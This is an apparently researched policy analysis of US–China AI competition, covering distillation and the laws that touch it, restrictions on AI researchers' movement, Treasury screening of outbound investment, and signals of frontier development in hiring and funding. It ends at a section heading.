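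Direct evidence of copying would not settle the question either. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government was finding watermarks of American models in many Chinese ones. Such traces can show that a model trained on American outputs, but not how much it gained from them. Some might come from the ordinary web, which contains a lot of text written by chatbots. A company could measure the gain by training the same model with and without the distilled answers, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

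### What existing law covers

Tiwari, a graduate law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, examines four areas of American law and finds a gap in each.

US copyright protects only works with human authors. An appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Copyright therefore doesn't protect most of the answers that a distiller collects from one model to train another.

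Trade-secret law could cover the weights, but a company that sells a model's answers to the public can hardly call them secret. Tiwari sees a possible argument for protecting them in *Compulife v. Newman*, where the defendants had a hacker copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could look up a single quote, but the court accepted that the whole database could be a trade secret and that using a bot to collect so many quotes was improper. Courts would have to stretch that reasoning to cover a customer who pays for each answer with the provider's permission.

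Contract law is the most direct tool, because the large AI companies forbid customers from using outputs to train competing systems. But the terms bind only the customers who agreed to them, so a company that gets the outputs from someone else may not be breaking any contract.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, prohibits unauthorised access to computers. A paying subscriber with a valid account has access, even if they use it for a forbidden purpose. The conduct Anthropic alleges may be easier to prosecute than Tiwari's example, because Anthropic says the accounts were fraudulent and that it does not sell Claude commercially in China.

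The government can also impose sanctions, which don't require a company to win in court. Fedasiuk thinks Washington already has the powers it needs and should use them against large-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. American firms, for instance, need a licence to supply specified goods to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Zhipu was on that list when it released the model that alarmed the House committees, so a listing does not stop a company from building strong models. Blocking sanctions are harsher, because they freeze a company's American assets and prohibit Americans from dealing with it. They could cost a Chinese laboratory much of its foreign revenue, but they might also leave American businesses unsure whether they could keep using its free models.

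### The bills in Congress

H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would have the Secretary of State identify foreign organisations that extract abilities from closed American models. The department would publish their names, and those named could face the Entity List or blocking sanctions. The bill was introduced on 15 April 2026 and referred first to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (US Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The committee had approved it without objection by late July. Its sponsor, Bill Huizenga, also offered the text as an amendment to another bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). In November Tiwari still listed the bill as in committee.

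The BLADE Act, a Senate bill on the same subject, dates from August. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated parts of it for possible inclusion in the year-end defence bill. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had cleared three measures for the defence bill, all about chips or the machines that make them.

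The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that the bill, introduced in October, would have NIST work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them. The House sent it to its science committee. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

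The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that critics of H.R. 8283 think its definition of extraction is too broad because it relies on breaches of companies' terms of service. Those are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its terms. The critics would define the offence as deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each organisation it names, instead of relying on what AI companies disclose, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

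### Distillation as ordinary practice

Fedasiuk argues that every AI laboratory uses distillation, and that American companies distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American companies also learn from Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. It also notes that it is awkward for companies to object to others training on their outputs after training their own models on pirated books and scraped web pages. One such company is Anthropic, which agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books.

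Fedasiuk's practical objection to banning distillation is stronger than the charge of hypocrisy. A ban could not be enforced, because anyone who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data. Making models impossible to distil would also protect two or three leading companies and disadvantage every smaller developer. His distinction between distillation and fraud avoids the enforcement problem, because a regulator can look for false identities and coordinated accounts without determining what each customer did with the answers.

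Even limits aimed at fraud burden honest users. Anthropic has tightened identity checks for educational, security-research and start-up accounts, whose holders are likely to have less time and money for paperwork than large customers. Its models also show a summary of their reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, which makes the output less useful for training but also makes it harder for customers to work out why a model gave a wrong answer. These burdens are easier to justify if distillation accounts for a large part of a rival's progress, but nobody knows how much it contributes.

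The current bills, H.R. 8283 and the BLADE Act, also apply only to foreign organisations, so an American company could distil a competitor's model without falling under either. Tiwari proposes a narrow federal law against large-scale extraction meant to replicate a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, benchmarking and testing whether products work together. But purpose is difficult to prove, and large companies could use such a law to threaten start-ups that had only used their models heavily. Domestic distillation mostly affects how American companies divide the market, whereas foreign distillation can undermine export controls. Contract law also already gives providers some protection against their own customers.

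## Researchers and engineers as a target

A company that distils a rival's model gets some of that model's abilities without hiring anyone who built it. But to train the next base model, it needs people who have managed large training runs or can quickly learn how. Governments compete to attract such people and sometimes try to stop them from helping a rival. According to press reports, China went further in 2026 and began to restrict where some of its leading private-sector AI staff could travel.

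### How people differ from chips and files

Experienced engineers have tacit knowledge that no training recipe contains and that takes months of shared work to pass on. Like chips, people are rivalrous, because a researcher who leaves for a competitor stops working for her old employer. Unlike a chip, she teaches her colleagues, who keep what they learned after she leaves.

Researchers and engineers can also choose what they work on. A smuggled chip runs whatever program its new owner loads, but a researcher can refuse a project, do it badly, quit, or tell a journalist about it. Even if a government prevents researchers from leaving the country, it can't force them to have good ideas.

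Sastry and colleagues count the people who label data and grade models' answers as human capital, along with researchers. This labeling and grading was a business worth an estimated $5 billion in 2023, and much of the work is done in developing countries where wages are lower. Developers can replace most of these workers, so the people a government might want to attract or hold back are the far smaller number who design models and run the training.

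### How many there are and where they trained

There is no agreed count of AI researchers and engineers. In 2017 the Canadian company Element AI estimated that fewer than 10,000 people in the world could do serious AI research, while the Chinese company Tencent counted about 300,000 AI researchers and practitioners. Most of the difference comes from how each company defined the group.

The core research group at a leading AI developer can be small. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the people named on DeepSeek's five main papers, and establishes the backgrounds of 201 of the 223. According to the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, 171 of the 201 had a current post at a Chinese university or research institute and 15 had one in the United States. Zegart and Johnston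 identify a key team of 31 among the 223.

Only 24 percent of the people behind DeepSeek's models had any ties to the United States, and 63 percent of those had stayed there for just one year, which leaves fewer than 20 people with a longer stay. Zegart and Johnston also report, in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, that more than half had never left China to study or work. An American ban on Chinese AI students could therefore have affected at most about a quarter of them.

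That quarter may have mattered more than its size suggests. In *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition*, an update of the study, Johnston and Zegart found that the 80 researchers with any American affiliation were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China, and most of the 13 who had spent five years or more in the United States went back.

These findings overstate how often Chinese researchers go home, because the study covered only people named on a Chinese company's papers. CSET found in 2019 that roughly 80 percent or more of foreigners with American AI doctorates stayed after graduating. MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, sampled researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. About 47 percent had taken their first degree in China and 18 percent in the United States, but 42 percent worked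 in the United States and 28 percent in China. The United States employs many more leading researchers than it educates as undergraduates, so it has more to lose than China if researchers stop moving between countries.

### Visas, licences and contracts

American companies often use H-1B visas to hire engineers from abroad. The law limits most new H-1B visas to 85,000 a year, so a company must first enter a lottery. If it wins a place, it files a petition describing the job, and the engineer then applies at a consulate. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new petitions for workers outside the country, initially for twelve months. A large AI company that pays its best researchers millions of dollars a year can afford the fee, but a university laboratory or a start-up often can't. The fee therefore favors rich employers, regardless of any risk the worker poses.

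A more precisely targeted US proclamation from 2020 bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of steering civilian technology to its armed forces. It denies these people American training, but they can still do similar research in China or a third country.

Export rules also affect foreign staff whom the government has already admitted. Showing them controlled technology counts as a *deemed export* to their home country. To comply, the employer has to:

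1. Check whether its technology is on the government's control list.
2. Find out the employee's citizenship and residence status. Holders of a green card, which gives permanent residence, count as Americans for this purpose.
3. Apply for a licence if the technology needs one for that country, and keep the employee away from it until the licence arrives.

The deemed export rule suits a secret chip design or manufacturing process, which a company can lock away, much better than the judgement an engineer picks up from colleagues. It also burdens an industry that hires worldwide, and the Commerce Department exempted deemed exports from its new licence requirements for chip technology in October 2022. The exemption spared companies many applications for engineers they already employed.

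In the same package of rules, the department required "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents and anyone physically in the country, to get a licence before supporting the production of advanced chips at plants in China, even if no American product was involved. Servicing a machine counted as support. American toolmakers withdrew staff from Chinese plants within days, and ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The *Wall Street Journal* counted at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 listed Chinese chip companies. One of them was Gerald Yin, founder of the toolmaker AMEC, which by 2025 was again listing him as a Chinese national.

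This rule was unusually powerful because the United States can punish its citizens wherever they live, and because complex machines need experienced technicians to keep them running. It is uncertain how much the rule contributed to China's chipmaking difficulties, since Washington cut off many of the machines at the same time. The rule covers only chipmaking, so it doesn't stop an American from joining a Chinese AI laboratory.

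Employers can themselves restrict researchers' movement through a *non-compete clause*, a contract term that stops someone from joining a competitor for a period after leaving. Google DeepMind reportedly uses clauses of up to a year in Britain, with pay. A year's delay matters when a leading method can become common knowledge within months. But employers choose whom to hold back to protect their business, even if the person wants to join a laboratory that takes more care over safety. California, where several of the largest AI developers are based, refuses to enforce such clauses. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in 1999 that this refusal helped Silicon Valley outgrow its rivals, because engineers carried ideas from one company to the next. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide in 2024, but a federal judge struck down the ban before it took effect, and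 the commission gave up its appeal in 2025.

### China's controls on travel

For years, China has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies, and state companies commonly hold their senior executives' passports. In 2026 China moved to control staff of private AI companies as well. The evidence includes a published regulation and accounts that unnamed people gave to reporters.

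China's regulation on exit and entry took effect on 15 September. The official text, Xinhua's *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), allows authorities to ban a Chinese citizen from leaving the country on three grounds. Two of them, fraud over travel documents and crimes abroad that endanger national security, carry bans of six months to three years. Under the remaining ground, which matters most for AI, the commerce ministry and other central departments can ban someone who has broken the rules on exporting technology, if the breach may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no maximum term for this ban.

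Officials must give a person barred from leaving China written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, but they may withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026), Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, says officials define national security so broadly that people could easily face bans without these protections. The Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026) reports that China's cyberspace regulator responded to such worries by saying the rules target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers.

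Commentators disagree about how far the regulation goes. Song and Guan (2026), of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say that it applies only to someone who has broken a rule, and that officials can't stop people from travelling just because of their occupation or employer. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), from a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, says that the regulation gives a clear legal basis for exit bans wherever national security may be at risk, even without a breach of export rules. Song and Guan's interpretation fits the wording better, but the difference may be small in practice because officials decide what counts as a breach. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore says in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will learn how China applies the rules only when there are actual cases.

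The other measure is a requirement to get permission before travelling. Bloomberg reported in May that agencies had begun to impose it on founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek (ThePrint, *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent*, 2026). Officials were choosing people by their importance to the country and not only by seniority or employer. Some private-sector engineers had previously needed only to report their travel plans. In late September, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). It was unclear whether this applied to the family of everyone on the list.

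China has not published this requirement, and it does not appear in the September regulation, which Song and Guan say creates no new general system of exit approval. The evidence for it is therefore weaker. Both reports rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either. Reuters said in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the first. Other outlets provide some support. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and the *Financial Times* reported that two co-founders of the start-up Manus could not leave China while officials investigated its sale to Meta.

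A proposal from October could make more AI staff subject to the published exit rules. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of controlled exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code, architecture or training techniques of the most advanced models. Song and Guan already advise companies to consider whether a conversation abroad could count as transferring controlled technology. If the proposal becomes law, an engineer who explained an unpublished training method to a foreign colleague might break export rules and risk an exit ban. Technology already in the public domain would stay exempt.

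### Whether restriction works

Travel approval makes it harder for foreign companies to recruit Chinese engineers or meet them in person, and a rule that covers families gives engineers who do travel a strong reason to return. These restrictions may protect the unpublished skills a company would lose if its staff left, but probably not the methods it has already published. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, for example, all publish model weights and technical reports, which foreign engineers can study without meeting anyone.

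The restrictions could also drive people away. ThePrint notes that they may make it harder for Chinese AI companies to recruit, and may push ambitious engineers to go abroad early in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict. Those who leave may never come back. This effect would take years to show, and its size is still unknown.

The best-known warning against driving researchers away is the case of Qian Xuesen, who came to the United States from China in 1935 to study. He became a leading rocket scientist and helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1950 the government accused him of having been a Communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave, officials detained him, then restricted his movements for five years while his knowledge of secret work went out of date. In 1955 they deported him to China as part of an exchange that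 freed captured American airmen. He went on to lead the Chinese missile programme. Dan Kimball, a former senior Navy official, called Qian's treatment the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

The case shows that expelling a scientist can give a rival someone able to build and run an entire programme. It is less clear how much China gained, because the Soviet Union also supplied missiles and engineers in the late 1950s, and China's first ballistic missile was a copy of a Soviet one. One person probably matters less in AI, since the key team at DeepSeek alone had 31 members. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. It led to several academics being prosecuted, and some of the cases collapsed. Researchers at Stanford found that departures of Chinese-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75 percent afterwards,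 and that about two-thirds of those who left went to China. Better pay and laboratories in China probably explain part of the rise.

Restricting people also requires officials to decide who matters, and no measure of skill is reliable enough. Johnston and Zegart found that the median citation count for DeepSeek's researchers rose from 249 to 681 between their two studies, partly because other researchers quickly cited the company's 2025 papers. An official who ranked these people by citations before 2025 would have underrated many of them. Beijing apparently relies on officials' judgement instead, which can consider unpublished work but leaves the people affected with no clear standard to appeal to.

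### Attracting people instead

Recruitment can strengthen one country and weaken its rival without coercion. Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI Talent Base* argues that the United States can no longer assume a natural lead in AI talent and should invest in attracting and keeping the best researchers and in science education at home. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told agencies to make it easier for AI experts to come to the United States. Since October 2025, young science and technology graduates have been able to get a Chinese K visa without a job offer from a Chinese employer.

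The figures on DeepSeek show a limit to this approach, which can't do much about people who never want to leave home. People who came to the United States for a year and went back are a more promising target. Policy could have kept some of them if they left because they couldn't get a visa or a permanent post, but it could have done little if they had always planned to return. Johnston and Zegart found that the length of a stay did not predict whether someone remained, so admitting people for longer may not be enough.

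Attracting researchers does not by itself make AI safer. A government that recruits the best ones may speed up the work it worries about, and it gains influence over them mainly because they now live under its laws. Recruitment works better for competing with a rival than for limiting what anyone builds.

### When staff act on their own

AI staff can also try to influence their employers. In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and around a dozen resigned. Google responded that June by announcing it would not renew the contract and publishing principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other contractors continued the work, and Google dropped the weapons pledge in February 2025.

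Staff don't always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within days and most of the directors left. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's commercial interests, but that power was of little use once nearly all the staff were ready to leave.

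In the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", staff addressed the speed of AI development itself. A protest about speed is harder to win than one about a contract, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors, whereas Google could give up Maven and lose little. Employees who resign in protest also leave the work to colleagues who don't share their concerns. A coordinated refusal by key staff at every leading company would have much more effect, but it would require agreement among people with very different views and large financial stakes.

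A regulator may gain more from what staff know than from their protests. An employee can reveal that a company skipped a safety test or understated a result, which measuring FLOP would not show. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks without retaliation, after former OpenAI employees had complained about agreements that forbade them to criticise the company. California's frontier AI law now protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. This protection works only if employees trust the courts, and it does not help people in countries where speaking to a foreign regulator could count as endangering national security.

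## Capital as a target: screening outbound investment

Chinese AI laboratories need money to pay the researchers whom Beijing wants to keep at home and to buy or rent chips. A government has little control over how a foreign laboratory spends its money, but it can forbid its own citizens and companies to invest in one. The United States has restricted some investment in Chinese AI since January 2025, and in October 2026 the Treasury Department proposed to ban nearly all private American investment in it.

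### What investors supply

Few companies can pay for a frontier model out of their existing income, and developers have to spend most of the money before the model has any paying customers. They therefore need investors or a rich parent company. Chinese developers without such a parent probably depend on investors more than their American rivals do, because they earn much less from their models.

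Money is as rivalrous and excludable as chips are, but it has many more sources. The best chips come from a few companies, whereas a fund in Shanghai or Riyadh can replace one in California.

The American case for screening investment rests partly on what investors bring besides money. President Biden's order of August 2023 listed standing, help with management, and access to talent, markets and further financing. US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) still refers to the "intangible benefits" that help companies succeed. A well-known fund can help a start-up find an experienced engineer or a large customer, and other investors often follow its lead. State funds may find this support harder to match than the cash, though nobody seems to have measured its value.

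### The rules in force since 2025

Congress considered screening outbound investment in 2018 but weakened or dropped the provisions, partly under pressure from business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026). Biden's order revived the idea but limited it to chips, quantum technology and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The Treasury published the detailed rules, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, in November 2024, and they took effect on 2 January 2025.

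The rules bind US persons, a term that here includes American companies. They cover stakes in private companies, joint ventures and new operations in China, but not purchases of publicly traded shares. The Treasury does not approve deals in advance. An investor has to find out what the Chinese company does, decide whether the rules prohibit the deal, and report a notifiable one within 30 days of completing it. For AI, the answer depends on what the system is for and how much compute went into training it:

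| Treatment | Purpose of the AI system | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for such use | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data is mainly biological sequences |
| Notifiable | Designed partly for those uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or control of robots | More than 10²³ FLOP |
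| Outside the rules | Anything else | 10²³ FLOP or less |

Meeting either test is enough. A notifiable deal also becomes illegal if the Chinese company is on certain American blacklists, as Zhipu is.

DeepSeek shows how much the prohibition could miss. Its V3 model, the base for the R1 model that alarmed Washington in January 2025, has 671 billion weights but uses only about 37 billion of them on each token. DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the weights in use, the usual rule of thumb gives:

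6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek's model used a third of the training compute at which the rules prohibit investment. Under the compute threshold alone, an American fund could have bought a stake in DeepSeek at the time and notified the Treasury afterwards.

The Treasury issued its first fine under the programme in July 2026. A subsidiary of an American company had invested $92,500 in a Chinese AI and robotics firm without reporting it, and the parent paid $200,000, according to ABC News' *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026). The investment was legal but had to be reported.

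### The proposal of October 2026

In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), which wrote the programme into law for seven years. The Act added Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the list of countries, and supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the list of technologies. It left the Treasury to decide which AI deals to ban and which to permit with notice.

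On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed to ban Americans from making covered investments in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, whatever the system's purpose or training compute. The notifiable category would no longer apply to AI. The draft calls AI "super intelligence" because an executive order of September 2026 requires agencies to use that term, but it covers ordinary software as well as frontier models. National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) points out that the COINS Act does not require a ban this broad.

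The proposed definitions would widen the rules further. An AI system would include any application that runs on a model, as well as AI-enabled robots, drones and self-driving cars. A company would count as a developer if it extended someone else's model, for example by building an agent on top of it. Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026) explains that the current rules cover such a company only if it substantially modifies the underlying model. A parent company that directs an affiliate's AI work could also be a developer. Holland & Knight expects the ban to affect most Chinese companies that sell a product with AI in it (*No Quantum Of Solace*, 2026). Companies that only use an off-the-shelf model internally would not be covered.

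The Treasury would also look more closely at where a company operates, and would count a firm registered outside China as Chinese if its managers mainly ran it from China. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) describes the Treasury's example of a company headquartered in the United States whose chief executive lives in a listed country and manages the business from there.

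The rule would still let Americans buy publicly traded shares and let a passive investor put up to $2 million into a foreign fund. ABC News reports that it would apply only to investments above $50,000, but Holland & Knight says this exception covers only notifiable deals, so it would not help anyone investing in AI.

The proposal is not yet law. The Treasury is taking comments until 7 December 2026 and has asked for alternatives to the flat ban. The COINS Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the 2025 rules apply until a new one takes effect.

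### Why the Treasury gave up on compute thresholds

The Treasury's stated reason is that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". It adds that the uses of an AI system have become harder to separate. National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* summarises the argument about compute, which is that developers now improve their models by other means, such as synthetic data and new post-training techniques. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had made a similar criticism of nearly every major AI regulation, and Goemans and colleagues make it in more detail.

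The reason is sound, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. But compute thresholds work worse for screening investment than for overseeing developers at home, for reasons that have little to do with post-training. A domestic regulator can demand a developer's records and punish false ones, whereas an American investor has to ask a Chinese start-up how much compute it used and can hardly check the answer. Investors in young companies also usually fund a training run before it happens, so the company's past compute use is a poor guide to what their money will buy.

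The 2025 rules also have no second stage of review. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends using a threshold as a first filter, after which regulators examine the model itself. The Treasury examines nothing before a deal closes, so the threshold alone determines whether the investment is legal. A threshold can be good enough for deciding whom to question but much too crude for deciding whether an investment is legal.

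The Treasury replaced the threshold with a ban that needs no measure of capability. The ban is easy to understand and hard to evade, but it treats a maker of warehouse robots like a developer of frontier models. The government can accept that imprecision more readily here than in domestic rules, because the burden falls on foreign companies and American investors rather than American developers. The Commerce Department still measures compute in its November rule on renting chips abroad, but it counts hardware capacity, which is easier to verify than a foreign company's account of its training. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) suggests watching whether the Commerce Department also drops compute measures when it revises its AI export controls.

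### China's controls on American money

Beijing also restricts some of the same investments. The best-known case is Manus, an AI agent that can plan and carry out multi-step tasks. Its Chinese parent, Butterfly Effect, raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American venture firm Benchmark. Manus then closed its China offices and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026).

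The move created problems for both governments. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify reviewing Benchmark's stake in a company that was now Singaporean, and thinks the wider definition of a Chinese company is probably meant to prevent similar cases. Manus also relied heavily on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so it was unclear whether it counted as an AI developer under the 2025 rules. Under the proposal, building the agent would be enough for it to count as one.

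Meta announced in December 2025 that it would buy Manus for more than $2 billion, and completed the purchase early in 2026. In April, while two of the founders were unable to leave China, the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to cancel the completed deal. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* says the agency based its authority on where Chinese teams had built the technology, and cites a *New York Times* report that developers were still working in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the sale. That report is hard to reconcile with the closure of the China offices. If it is right, Beijing had a much stronger claim to the company than its Singapore address implied.

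*Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026) reports that by June Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus. Two months later Manus said it would operate independently again, which China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) calls a rare unwinding of a cross-border technology deal. A government can therefore reverse an investment more completely than it can recall a set of weights, though it can't reverse everything. Meta had already built the technology into some of its products, and its engineers had spent months working with the people who made it. The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that someone briefed on China's decision to block the deal told the *Financial Times* it was meant mostly as a warning to others and as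 leverage before a summit with President Trump.

Washington restricts American investment in China because it worries that American money and contacts will strengthen Chinese developers, while Beijing restricts it because it worries that American buyers will take Chinese technology and staff. Both can be right, because a venture stake and a takeover have different effects. Benchmark's $75 million helped a Chinese team grow, and Meta's purchase would have put that team to work for an American company. American rules that discouraged such purchases could keep skilled engineers in China.

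Beijing may also have begun to control smaller investments. IBTimes UK, citing another outlet, reports that Moonshot AI, StepFun and ByteDance now need government approval before accepting American capital. If that is accurate and Beijing often refuses, China would itself be blocking some of the investments that the Treasury bans.

### How much difference the rules make

American investors used to take part in a large share of China's AI funding. In a 2023 report, CSET found that they joined 401 of the 2,299 investments in Chinese AI companies between 2015 and 2021, or 17 percent. Those 401 deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37 percent of the total invested. The Americans' own share was smaller, because the $40.2 billion includes money from Chinese and other investors in the same deals.

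American venture investment in China, across all sectors, fell from $32.9 billion in 2021 to $9.7 billion in 2022, the year before the Biden order, according to the data company PitchBook. Beijing's crackdown on its own technology companies and worsening relations between the two countries had already made China less attractive to investors, so the screening programme cannot be credited with the whole decline.

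The Treasury received about 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI in the programme's first 21 months, or about 57 a year. CSET's 401 deals also average 57 a year, but this is a coincidence and not evidence that investment held steady. The notifications include chip companies and leave out both small AI developers and deals that investors abandoned because of the rules. Abandoned deals are the best measure of what the rules prevented, but nobody has to report them.

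Chinese AI developers have had other sources of money to replace American capital. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that worried Washington most in 2025, rose without American investors because High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, paid for its early work. Saudi Aramco's venture arm joined a funding round for Zhipu in 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese state set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and funds owned by the city of Hangzhou invested in Zhipu that March. Zhipu and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and the programme still allows Americans to buy those shares on the exchange.

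Even the intangible benefits of American investment can remain after the capital leaves. In 2023 Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known American venture firms, split off its Chinese business as HongShan, which became an early investor in Moonshot AI. HongShan's partners kept the experience and contacts they had gained at Sequoia.

Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can. That is plausible for a young company that no one else will fund, but much less so for Alibaba, which got permission to buy only a small fraction of the chips it wanted and evidently had enough money. The rules probably matter most for start-ups between these extremes, which can find Chinese money but would grow faster with an experienced foreign backer.

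The flat ban would also reduce what the Treasury knows about Chinese AI. Investors currently report notifiable deals, which shows officials which companies are raising money, from whom and for what. The proposal would ban such deals in AI, so those reports would stop, except for late ones and admissions of violations. An American fund with a board seat also learns about a company's hiring and its plans for new clusters, and a US court can order that fund, but not a state fund in Hangzhou, to hand over what it knows.

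The proposal offers a partial substitute by letting anyone send the Treasury confidential information about companies that may fall under the rules, according to National Law Review's *Revised Outbound Investment Rule Extends Coverage to Biotech and 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). These tips would come mostly from competitors and former employees, and would probably be patchier than legally required reports. To deny money to the most advanced developers while still monitoring the rest, the Treasury could ban investment in named companies and keep the notification requirement for all the others. Officials would have to decide which companies to name based on what they knew about each one's models, chips and customers, and update the list as new companies appeared.

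## Detecting frontier development from hiring, funding and data purchases

Hiring, data purchases and cloud contracts leave traces, and so do investments that must be reported to the Treasury. A government that can't control these inputs may still learn from them that someone is preparing to train a frontier model. The government might be looking for a domestic developer that should have notified its regulator, or for a foreign laboratory that is breaking an international agreement.

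Most planning for such agreements has focused on physical evidence. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Six would use satellites to find hidden data centres, but only two would monitor where researchers work, and only two would use financial intelligence.

The signals differ in who can see them and how soon. Apart from construction times, the lead times in this table are rough judgements:

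| Signal | Who can see it | When it appears | What looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and departures | Anyone, from job adverts and online profiles; visa and tax officials in more detail | Months to a year before a large training run | Ordinary turnover, or a company building products on other firms' models |
| Researchers who stop publishing | Anyone who follows the field closely | Up to a year after they go quiet | Company secrecy, a promotion, a change of career |
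| Fundraising and filings | Investors and banks; the public, if the company has to file | Up to a year or more before a run | Money for sales staff or for serving users |
| Data licences and labelling contracts | The supplier, and sometimes its shareholders | Months before a release | Search engines, academic work, tuning of small models |
| Cloud contracts | The cloud company; its shareholders, if the contract is very large | Weeks to two years before a run | Serving users, scientific computing |
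| Data-centre construction, power and cooling | Satellite operators, electricity companies, planning offices | Months to three years before a run | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines |

### Hiring and departures

Few people have managed a very large training run, so their job changes are informative. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme unnoticed. Some evidence of hiring is already public. For example, the US Department of Labor publishes data from employers' applications for H-1B workers, including job titles, pay and places of work.

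Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, shows how much outsiders can infer from a company's founders and funding. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. That September it raised $1 billion with about ten employees and no product. Anyone who knew the founders' careers could tell that the company planned serious AI research, but not when or whether it would train a large model.

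Hiring is a weaker sign of frontier development at a large company, which may employ the same kind of engineer to run its chatbot, adapt an open-weight model or train a new one. Job titles rarely show which of these an engineer will do.

### Flyorov's inference from silence

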